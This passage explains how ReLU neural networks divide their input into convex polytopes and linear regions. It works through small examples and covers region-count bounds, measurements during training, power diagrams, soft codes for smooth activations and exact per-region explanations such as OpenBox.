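# Polytopes and Piecewise-Linear Regions as a Framework for Interpreting Neural Networks

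## How a ReLU network divides its input into regions

A neural network transforms one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another through a series of layers. Many networks use a simple switching element called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. These units divide the network's input space into flat-sided regions, usually a great many. Within each region, the whole network, however deep, multiplies the input by one fixed matrix and adds one fixed vector.

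Theorists have studied these regions since about 2010, mostly to measure how complicated a function a network can express. Interpretability researchers later asked whether describing a trained network in terms of these regions also helps explain what it has learned and how it computes it. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed treating groups of neighbouring regions as the basic units of such an explanation. Whether that works has to be tested by experiment, but the geometry is exact and can be checked on a small network with school algebra.

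### One small network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias, to get a total z. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), so it is on, with output z, when z is positive, and off, with output 0, otherwise. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. If each row of a matrix W contains one neuron's weights and a vector b contains the biases, the layer maps an input vector x to ReLU(Wx + b), with the ReLU applied to each entry separately. The final layer usually has no ReLU.

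Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input (2, 1), h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 3. Both neurons are on, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and removing them gives y = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. This also equals 3 at (2, 1), and the formula holds at every point where both neurons are on.

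Neuron h₁ switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neuron h₂ along the line x₁ = x₂. The two lines cut the plane into four pieces, each with its own formula:

| h₁, h₂ | Where | y |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ |
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

All four formulas are affine maps, meaning a linear map plus a constant, x → Ax + b. (Much of the literature says "linear" where it means affine, and the term "linear region" inherits the habit.)

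### The whole network as one matrix

Deleting ReLUs by hand works at any depth, and matrices make it systematic. Fix which neurons in a layer are on. The ReLU then acts as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and the layer computes D(Wx + b), which is affine. Affine maps composed with affine maps stay affine, so for L layers the matrix of the whole network is

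A = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁ W₁

The constant term is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the matrices the network applies after adding it. The last layer contributes b_L, the layer before it contributes W_L D_(L−1) b_(L−1), and so on down to the first layer.

In the example, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ = (−1, 0) and W₂ = (2, −1). For the state 10, D₁ has diagonal (1, 0). Then W₂D₁ = (2, 0), so A = (2, 2) and the constant is −2, as in the table.

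A is also the gradient of the network at x. The linear approximation it gives is exact until the input crosses a region boundary, whereas for a smooth curved function the approximation gets worse with distance. The network is nonlinear because the D matrices depend on x.

Crossing one boundary flips one diagonal entry. When the pattern changes from 10 to 11, A changes from (2, 2) to (1, 3). The difference, (−1, 1), is the output weight of h₂, −1, times its input weights, (1, −1). This adds −(x₁ − x₂) to the output, which is zero on the boundary, where x₁ = x₂. Neighbouring maps therefore agree where they meet, so the output is continuous even though its slope changes abruptly.

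The idea dates from about the time the ReLU became popular. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, noted briefly that N rectified units with zero bias can divide the surface of a sphere into 2ᴺ regions, given enough dimensions, with a different linear model in each. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, described a deep rectifier network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters, where the input's only nonlinear effect is to select which neurons are active. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, formally defined the regions and began to count them, and the count became a standard measure of what a network can express.

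### Spline codes, and a boundary that bends

The strings 11, 10, 01 and 00 are names for the regions. Black and colleagues call such a string a spline code, while other authors call it an activation pattern or a configuration. The set of inputs that share a code is a polytope. Geometers reserve that word for bounded shapes, so strictly it does not apply to the four regions above, which extend to infinity, but interpretability researchers use it for both bounded and unbounded regions.

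With one layer, the boundaries are straight lines (in higher dimensions, flat hyperplanes). A second layer changes the picture. Add a neuron that takes h₁ and h₂ as its inputs:

g = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ − 1) = ReLU(y − 1)

This neuron switches where y = 1, but y has four formulas, one for each first-layer code. Where the code is 10, y = 1 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. Where the code is 11, y = 1 on the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 3. The two lines meet at (0.75, 0.75), which is on the line x₁ = x₂ where h₂ switches. The boundary of g therefore follows the first line from the upper left, bends at this point, and continues to the right along the second. In the other two pieces y never exceeds 0, so g has no boundary there.

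Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that for all but a negligible set of weights, the boundary of a neuron in a later layer is flat inside each region made by the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron.

Three neurons allow eight codes, and only six occur:

| Code (h₁, h₂, g) | Where | g |
|---|---|---|
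| 111 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + 3x₂ > 3 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 |
| 110 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 3 | 0 |
| 101 | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |
| 100 | x₁ ≤ x₂, 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0 |
| 010 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 000 | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

The codes 001 and 011 are missing because g is on only when y > 1, and when h₁ is off, y equals −h₂, which is never positive. Deep networks have many dependencies like this one, so 2 to the power of the number of neurons is a poor estimate of how many polytopes a network has.

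Black and colleagues define the code for any run of consecutive layers, including runs that start after the raw input. The polytopes then divide the input space of the first layer in the run. When the run starts partway through the network, this is an activation space, made up of the possible vectors that the earlier layers pass on. The code also records a route through the network, since it lists which neurons pass a signal on.

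### Why every polytope is convex

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in Theorem 4.1 of *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the inputs sharing one code always form a convex polytope. The proof goes layer by layer, as the code 101 illustrates.

The first-layer totals are affine in x, so each first-layer state is a linear inequality that defines a half-plane. The unit h₁ is on when x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0, and h₂ is off when x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. With those two states fixed, y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, so g is on when 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 > 0, which also defines a half-plane. The same would hold for a third layer, because its inputs are affine in x once the earlier states are fixed. The polytope is the overlap of all these half-planes. It is convex because if two points satisfy all the inequalities,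 so does every point between them.

For ReLUs, the argument needs one inequality per neuron. Chu and colleagues count two because their theorem covers activation functions with any number of straight pieces, where each neuron's total has to lie between two endpoints. Some of the inequalities are redundant. For polytope 101, x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 already implies x₁ + x₂ > 1, so the boundary of h₁ never touches that polytope.

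A code occurs exactly when some point satisfies all of its inequalities. The code 011 does not occur, because its inequalities include x₁ > x₂ and −x₁ + x₂ > 1, which contradict each other. In larger networks, one can check this with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities.

### Polytopes are not the same as linear regions

The convexity proof fixes the state of every neuron, including neurons whose state doesn't affect the output. If g is the output of the three-neuron network, the last column of the table shows that four of the six polytopes have the same map, the constant 0. These four all touch, so they form a single linear region, which is a largest connected set on which the network computes one affine map. The network therefore has six polytopes but only three linear regions.

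The zero region isn't convex. The points (0, 1.4) and (2.8, 0) both lie in it, since y = 0.8 at each, but their midpoint (1.4, 0.7) lies outside it, since y = 1.5 and g = 0.5 there.

Hanin and Rolnick show that every linear region is, ignoring boundaries, a union of polytopes, so there are never more linear regions than polytopes. They also criticize the literature for often conflating the two. For typical weights this matters little, because most polytopes have different maps from their neighbours. Neighbouring polytopes merge into one linear region when a later part of the network blocks the signal (a switched-off g in the example, a whole layer outputting zero in theirs) or when they happen to have the same map.

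Papers still define "linear region" in different ways. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term for every cell with its own activation pattern. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in use and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. The network with output g has six regions if we count codes, four if we count the fewest convex pieces that fit together edge to edge, and three if we count connected pieces.

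For interpretation, the choice between polytopes and linear regions matters more than the number of each. Linear regions depend only on the function, so two networks that compute the same function have the same linear regions, but their polytopes can differ because polytopes also depend on the wiring. For example, the codes 010 and 000 differ in the state of h₂, but that difference doesn't affect g. Merging the two polytopes therefore loses no information about the network's output, though it hides a difference that may matter to someone studying how the network computes that output.

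### Features, directions and superposition

The description so far doesn't explain what any region means. A modern network has too many weights for anyone to understand at once, so interpreters look for parts they can understand separately and then recombine. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this property decomposability, and researchers disagree about which parts have it.

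Interpretability researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input, such as "contains a dog's nose", that the network represents internally. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively choose the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with it.

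Single neurons are the obvious candidates for representing features. Some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on both dog noses and metal poles.

The usual next candidate is a direction, which is a linear combination of neurons. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

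A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than n features in that space by using directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When each feature was present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

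The pentagon shows how features in superposition interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest, leaving 0.69 for the feature that is present. When two features are present with an absent one between them, the absent feature reads 0.62 and the present ones only 0.19 each, so only the absent feature survives the same bias and ReLU. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse enough that such collisions are rare, and it relies on the nonlinearity to remove interference. The trade-off is much better in high dimensions, because the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated these effects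 in toy models and said that it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

(Their paper also talks about polytopes. Those are the shapes that feature directions form, like the pentagon, and have nothing to do with regions that share a spline code.)

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which have several parts that the small network above lacks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Barez and colleagues describe a layer as turning the stream h into h′ = h + Attn(h) and then into h′ + MLP(h′).

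Attn is attention, the part that moves information between positions. At each position, it takes the dot product of a "query" vector with the "key" vector of each position it can draw on. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". The weights and the values both depend on the input, and attention multiplies them together.

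The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a network of the kind described above, applied separately at each position, but it usually has a different activation function. Normalisation layers, which the equations leave out, rescale a vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

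Many transformers replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its graph looks like a ReLU's with the corner rounded off. At z = −1, GELU gives about −0.16, while a ReLU gives 0. GELU also has no threshold that separates an "off" range from an "on" range.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU, which computes two linear functions of the input, passes one through a smooth curve (z times the logistic sigmoid of z) and multiplies the result by the other, entry by entry. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU MLP contains no ReLUs, so it has no on/off ReLU states to form the digits of a spline code.

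## What proofs and measurements say about the number and shape of the regions

The largest possible number of regions in a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth, but the usual number barely depends on depth. Training also changes the usual number less than one might expect.

### The largest possible number

In a single layer on two inputs, every neuron contributes one straight line, and we can count the pieces by adding the lines one at a time. If a new line crosses k earlier lines at different points, those crossings cut it into k + 1 segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. The first line therefore adds one region, the second adds two, and eight lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions. The same argument in d dimensions gives, for n neurons,

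C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. The formula assumes hyperplanes in general position (in the plane, no two parallel and no three through one point), which random weights produce with probability 1. When n is at most d, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every code occurs. When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!.

Depth can beat this. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use early layers to fold the input space, so that later layers repeat their work in many places. Take a first layer of four neurons, two for each of two inputs. For an input t, the pair can supply

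ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1)

Consider a network with two inputs and two layers of four ReLU neurons. In the first layer, two neurons can take each input t and compute max(0, t) and max(0, t − 1). The next layer's weights can combine these into max(0, t) − 2 max(0, t − 1), which equals t between 0 and 1 and 2 − t between 1 and 2. Applied to both inputs, this function folds the square from (0, 0) to (2, 2) like a sheet of paper, stacking its four unit squares. Any pattern that the second layer produces on the folded square therefore appears four times in the original. The second layer's four neurons can cut the folded square into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces, so the network can have at least 4 × 11 = 44 regions, compared with at most 37 for the same eight neurons in one layer.

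For L layers with widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With eight neurons the advantage is slight, but it compounds:

| Neurons, on two inputs | All in one layer | Layers of four, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 44 |
| 12 | 79 | 176 |
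| 20 | 211 | 2,816 |
| 40 | 821 | 2,883,584 |

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) improves the lower bound on the maximum number of regions when every layer is at least three times as wide as the input. It replaces each ⌊nᵢ/d⌋ with ⌊nᵢ/d⌋ + 1, which raises the bound from 198 to 352 for two layers of six neurons on two inputs. A ReLU network with N neurons can have at most 2ᴺ regions, because there are only 2ᴺ possible codes.

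These lower bounds concern the best possible weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to such weights preserves all the regions, so random weights have a nonzero chance of doing as well. That chance may be tiny, though. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. When they added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

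### The usual number

Hanin and Rolnick's main result is that, when the weights are random, the average number of linear regions crossed by a line through the input space is proportional to the line's length and to the total number of neurons. The number of layers those neurons form makes little difference.

As the input moves along the line, a neuron's total z rises and falls, and a boundary appears wherever z passes through zero. Crossing zero many times takes either steep slopes or a bias tuned to the narrow band in which z oscillates. With moderate slopes and a spread-out bias, z crosses zero only a few times per unit of length. This holds in the tenth layer as well as in the first, so the layers add boundaries instead of multiplying them.

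The proof requires that the weights have a probability density and that the biases have one given the weights. Setting all biases to zero violates the second condition. The upper bound also needs limits on the size of the neurons' gradients and on how tightly the biases concentrate. Standard random initialization satisfies these conditions as long as the network isn't too deep for its width. The limits aren't guaranteed to hold after training, which is why the measurements below matter.

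Even along a line, a network usually has far fewer affine pieces than it could. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that a line can cross at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) pieces in a network whose layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons. For three layers of 32 neurons, this maximum is 35,937, whereas Hanin and Rolnick's result suggests that about 96 is usual. Qi and colleagues also tried to train three-layer networks to reproduce functions with a known number of pieces. By their bound, eight pieces require at least 3 neurons, but the smallest network that learned an eight-piece function to within 0.02 had 150 neurons. No network of up to 192 neurons learned a 24-piece function to that accuracy.

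Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns extends the result from lines to whole volumes and from linear regions to polytopes. For a network with N ≥ d neurons, the expected number of polytopes per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on the limits on gradients and biases. The theorem covers sufficiently large cubes and networks without shared weights. This excludes convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect the result to extend to them. Apart from T, the bound has the same form as the count nᵈ/d! for a single layer. From a heuristic argument, they also predict that deep and shallow networks with equally many neurons have about the same total number of polytopes.

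The "surprisingly few" in that paper's title means few relative to the maximum. Even a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 784-pixel images as input, makes more than 10^1,000 polytopes.

### What training does to the count

Hanin and Rolnick tested the prediction for lines on fully connected networks trained to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images from MNIST. In each of six runs, they drew 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and counted the linear regions exactly. Before training, the number of regions on a line was very close to the number of neurons. It fell a little early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value while the networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images.

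They also measured how far 10,000 random points lay from the nearest boundary. This distance is exactly the smallest value, across all neurons, of the size of a neuron's total z divided by the length of its gradient. The average distance stayed between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. For N = 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, in a space of 784 dimensions. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, which means that many very small regions lie among larger ones. A slight change to an image is usually enough to leave the region where its exact affine map applies, which seriously limits any explanation of a network based on the map at one input.

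In planes through the origin and two training images, Hanin and Rolnick counted about N²/2 polytopes before training, as predicted. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count again dipped slightly and recovered. Because recognising digits is easy, they also tried tasks where having more regions should help. They randomised some of the MNIST labels, and they trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The counts rose somewhat with the amount memorised, but never exponentially, and training failed when the task became too hard.

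The total number of regions can stay stable while their locations change. After training, Hanin and Rolnick saw a slight shift towards larger regions around their sample points, as Novak, Bahri and colleagues had reported in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Later work focused on the density of regions near the data, or "local complexity". Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, estimated it for polytopes by counting the neuron boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of each point. In classifiers up to the size of convolutional networks for small photographs, they found that late in training these boundaries move away from the training examples and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They connect this with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted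 its training data. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, study linear regions instead and prove that networks with low-dimensional internal representations have lower local complexity.

The density of boundaries between classes is more promising for interpretation than the total number of regions, because it gives some information about where the network's boundaries lie. There is no reason to expect an untrained network's boundaries to be concentrated between classes.

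### Layers as splines and as power diagrams

So far the regions have been things to count. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, describe how a layer's weights determine the regions, using splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. Fitting a spline normally means choosing both the pieces and the places where they meet. The second choice is unnecessary for a max-affine spline, a function of the form

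max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a_R·x + b_R)

The value at each x is the largest of the R affine functions, so their slopes and offsets determine the partition. A ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), has two pieces. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several activations, also has this form. A layer is a stack of such maxima, which Balestriero and Baraniuk call a max-affine spline operator, and a network is a composition of these operators. Each output of a layer is convex in that layer's input, but the network as a whole usually isn't convex because later layers can subtract earlier outputs, as in the folding construction.

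Balestriero and Baraniuk connect the partition with K-means clustering, which assigns each point to its nearest centre. A ReLU layer does nearly the same thing. *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, on which they worked with two colleagues, identifies the partition as a power diagram (*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019)). In a power diagram, each cell has a centre μ and a weight ρ, and a point x belongs to the cell for which

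‖x − μ‖² − ρ

is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each point simply belongs to its nearest centre. A larger weight enlarges a cell at the expense of its neighbours.

The proof for a ReLU layer takes a few lines. Let s be any code, with entries sᵢ equal to 0 or 1, and add up the totals of the neurons that s marks as on:

s₁(w₁·x + b₁) + … + s_n(w_n·x + b_n)

This sum is largest when it includes exactly the positive totals, so the code that maximises it is the actual code of x. The sum equals μ·x + β, where μ is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on in s, and β is the sum of their biases. Since ‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μ·x + ‖μ‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every code, maximising μ·x + β is the same as minimising ‖x − μ‖² − ρ, with ρ = ‖μ‖² + 2β. This minimisation defines a power diagram with one centre μ for each code, in which codes that never occur have empty cells.

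For the two-neuron layer introduced earlier, with weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and biases −1 and 0, the centres and weights are:

| Code | Centre μ | Weight ρ | ‖x − μ‖² − ρ at x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | (1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |

The smallest value belongs to 11, and both neurons are indeed on at (2, 1).

The centre of a region may lie outside it. If the bias of h₁ changes from −1 to −3, the centre of region 10 is still (1, 1), but h₁ is now off at that point, so the point is no longer in the region. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to the power diagram's weights, which it calls radii and which shift the boundaries without moving the centres. In a deep network, the second layer makes a power diagram in its own input space, which subdivides each first-layer cell, and later layers subdivide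 the resulting cells in the same way. Every final region still has a centre and a radius that one can calculate without finding any other region.

### Soft codes for smooth activations

All of this depends on each neuron being either on or off. For smooth activations, Balestriero and Baraniuk propose replacing that choice with a probability, in *From Hard to Soft* (2018). A ReLU picks the larger of 0 and z. Suppose the neuron instead picks z with probability

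p = 1/(1 + e^(−βz))

and 0 otherwise, where β sets how sharp the choice is. The average output is then pz. With β = 1, this is the smooth curve inside SwiGLU. As β grows it approaches a ReLU, and at β = 0 it is the straight line z/2. GELU has the same form, with the normal probability from its definition as p. A soft spline code is the list of these probabilities, and the diagonal matrices D from the exact calculation now contain numbers between 0 and 1.

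The product of those matrices still gives the correct output at x. But the probabilities change as the input changes, so the formula holds only at that point, not throughout a region. The product is also no longer the gradient. For example, at z = 0.5 with β = 1, p is 0.62 while the slope of pz is 0.74.

Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 would restore definite codes, but no resulting cell would have a single affine map, and the cells would have flat sides only in the first layer, because the totals of later layers are curved functions of the input. Rounding also discards a lot of information. If 100 neurons each have an independent 90% chance of being in their more likely state, the most likely code has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A soft code describes reasonably well how far each neuron is open, but it doesn't define regions that can be counted. Black and colleagues mention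 "soft" polytopes as a possible extension of their proposal to GELU networks. How well this works depends on how many neurons operate near zero, where their states are least definite.

### Counting every region in small networks

Recent software can list all the regions of a small trained network. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) start from the code of one input and flip each digit in turn. For each flip, they use a linear program to check whether that neuron's boundary borders the current polytope. If it does, they add the polytope on the other side to the queue of polytopes to explore. They trained networks with one to four layers of 4, 8 or 16 neurons to separate three clusters of points, five times for each design, and counted the polytopes in the entire input space.

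Their results provide a direct test of the claim that depth hardly matters. The table compares networks with four inputs and the same number of neurons. The one-layer numbers are calculated from the formula, and the others are averages of Gaines and Bi's counts.

| Neurons | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,517 | 2,245 | 448 |
| 32 | 41,449 | 42,243 | 35,767 |
| 64 | 679,121 | not measured | about 624,000 |

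Depth makes little difference except in the very narrow network with four neurons per layer. Montúfar and colleagues' lower bound shows that a network with four layers of 16 neurons can have over 42 billion linear regions on four inputs. The trained networks had about 624,000 polytopes, and so at most that many linear regions. Separating three clusters is an easy task, but together with Hanin and Rolnick's memorisation experiments, this gap is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce the folding constructions.

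In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) count the polytopes inside a box where every input lies between −1 and 1. A single layer of 64 neurons produced 742 polytopes with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five. With four inputs, going from two layers of 32 neurons to four raised the count from 256,653 to 2,294,901. They interpret this as an effect of depth, but each added layer also adds 32 neurons. With four inputs and a fixed total of 64 neurons, they count 188,312 polytopes with one layer, 256,653 with two and 163,502 with four, which shows no consistent trend.

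Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, had a clearer effect in their experiments. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, a network with four such connections had 21,263 polytopes after 5,000 epochs, compared with 7,026 for the same network without them. The network with skip connections had only 5,658 at epoch 100, so long training can increase the count several times.

Training can also drastically reduce the number of regions. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in the plane with random labels, and counted regions within the same kind of box. They define linear regions, but their procedure follows activation patterns, so the counts are of polytopes. The networks began with about 1,151 polytopes. After 50,000 epochs the average was 4,229 for 500 points, 1,925 for 2,000 points, 621 for 5,000 and 41 for 10,000. The networks trained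 on 10,000 points had failed to form a useful decision boundary.

The collapse means that most neurons never switch inside the box. Each neuron that does switch there adds at least one polytope, so a network with 41 polytopes has at most 40 such neurons. The other 56 or more are always on or always off throughout the box. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses these neurons, called stable neurons, to simplify networks. One can delete those that are always off and replace the ReLU with the identity in those that are always on.

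It is unclear how general the collapse is. With 5,000 points, plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 polytopes at epoch 10,000, not far below the starting count, while the standard setting left 452. The starting counts also vary strangely little, with a standard deviation of at most 3 over five seeds, while Gaines and Bi's counts for trained networks of several layers often vary by 10% or more. The runs may therefore not be fully independent.

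### How the regions fit together

Two polytopes are neighbours if they share a face, so crossing one neuron's boundary leads from one to the other. Gaines and Bi prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the average number of neighbours is at most 2d for a network with d inputs, however wide or deep it is. The partition resembles a grid of cubes in this respect, since each cube in a grid has exactly 2d neighbours. The three-neuron network with six polytopes has seven shared faces, so its polytopes have 2.3 neighbours on average, against a limit of 4. In Gaines and Bi's largest networks, with 64 neurons on five inputs, the average was 9.8 against a limit of 10.

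They also bound the number of faces one must cross to get from any polytope to any other, and this bound grows with width and depth but doesn't depend on the input dimension. The networks with 64 neurons and five inputs had around 5 million polytopes, but the most distant pairs were only about 71 crossings apart. The number of digits in which two polytopes' codes differ can understate this distance, because the route may cross the same bent boundary more than once.

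Polytopes that contain data differ from the average polytope. In networks trained on digits, photographs and house prices, Gaines and Bi found that these polytopes tended to have more than 2d neighbours. In the two classifiers they were also more likely than other polytopes to extend to infinity, but in the house-price network they were less likely to. Statistics over all polytopes may therefore misdescribe the few that a network uses in practice. Gaines and Bi suggest, but did not test, that a classifier may concentrate its complexity between the classes and leave the data in the outer regions, while a network that predicts a number has to fit the data points themselves. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* describes each region by its volume, elongation and number of boundaries.

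### What enumeration costs

The networks in these experiments are tiny because the computation required grows so quickly with network size. For L layers of width w on d inputs, Wei and colleagues estimate that the worst case requires solving about L · w^(dL+1) linear programs. Gaines and Bi had to stop at 8 million polytopes for two networks of 128 neurons, although both had few inputs. One had eight, and the other was the end of an image classifier, which took a 10-dimensional internal representation as input. If the second has about as many polytopes as a single layer of 128 neurons, roughly 2 × 10¹⁴, they visited about one in thirty million. They then added the polytopes containing 10,000 training points, but the rest of their sample comes from around the starting point.

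In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) sample activation patterns to obtain probable lower bounds on the number of regions without enumerating them all. Sampling inputs at random is less reliable because it easily misses small regions, especially in high dimensions. Finding the polytope that contains a given input takes a single run of the network, and finding its neighbours also requires linear programs. An interpreter can therefore examine the polytopes of particular inputs in a large network, but has no prospect of listing every polytope.

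### What a count can tell an interpreter

The number of regions limits how complicated a network's behaviour can be. If a line between two images crosses 50 polytopes, the output along it has at most 50 straight pieces. A sudden fall in the count reveals neurons that have stopped switching. A local count shows where the function can change slope, but not by how much. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* notes that earlier work found many regions with similar affine maps in trained networks, so a network can be less nonlinear than its number of regions suggests.

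The number of regions doesn't show whether a network has learned anything. A randomly initialised network has about as many regions as a trained one, and in both networks every region is convex and has an affine map. The count also doesn't depend on the partition's scale. Hanin and Rolnick prove that multiplying all the biases by the same positive number stretches or shrinks the whole partition without changing the number of polytopes. The final layer has no ReLUs, so replacing its weights with random numbers leaves every polytope in place but makes the network's answers useless.

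Evidence that regions are meaningful therefore has to come from where they lie relative to the data or from what their affine maps compute. For example, the density of boundaries might differ within and between classes of images. For both kinds of evidence, the natural control is an untrained network with the same architecture, because any pattern that also appears there comes from the architecture or the data, not from learning.

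## Exact explanations computed from small ReLU networks

The affine map of a single region can explain the network's output for an input in that region. Suppose a bank's network computes a risk score, and the map for one applicant has a coefficient of −0.02 on income in thousands of dollars. Each extra thousand dollars then lowers that applicant's score by exactly 0.02, as long as the other inputs don't change and the applicant stays in the same region. Most methods for explaining a prediction can only estimate this effect.

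### How OpenBox derives an explanation

Chu and colleagues, who proved that polytopes are convex, built a method called OpenBox on this idea. For one input it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the input's spline code.
2. Compute the affine map for that code. It gives the class scores as Wx + b, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Each class has one row of W, whose entries are its "decision features".
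3. Write down the inequalities that bound the polytope. Their coefficients explain why the input falls in this region.
4. Delete the redundant inequalities.

To explain a whole network, OpenBox repeats this for all the training inputs and stores a new map whenever an input produces a new code. It computes no map for a region without training data until a new input lands there. For a fixed design of hidden layers, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of training inputs times their dimension.

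The decision features for a single class, such as "coat", have partly arbitrary coefficients. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no prediction. The row for "coat" minus the row for "pullover" decides between those two classes.

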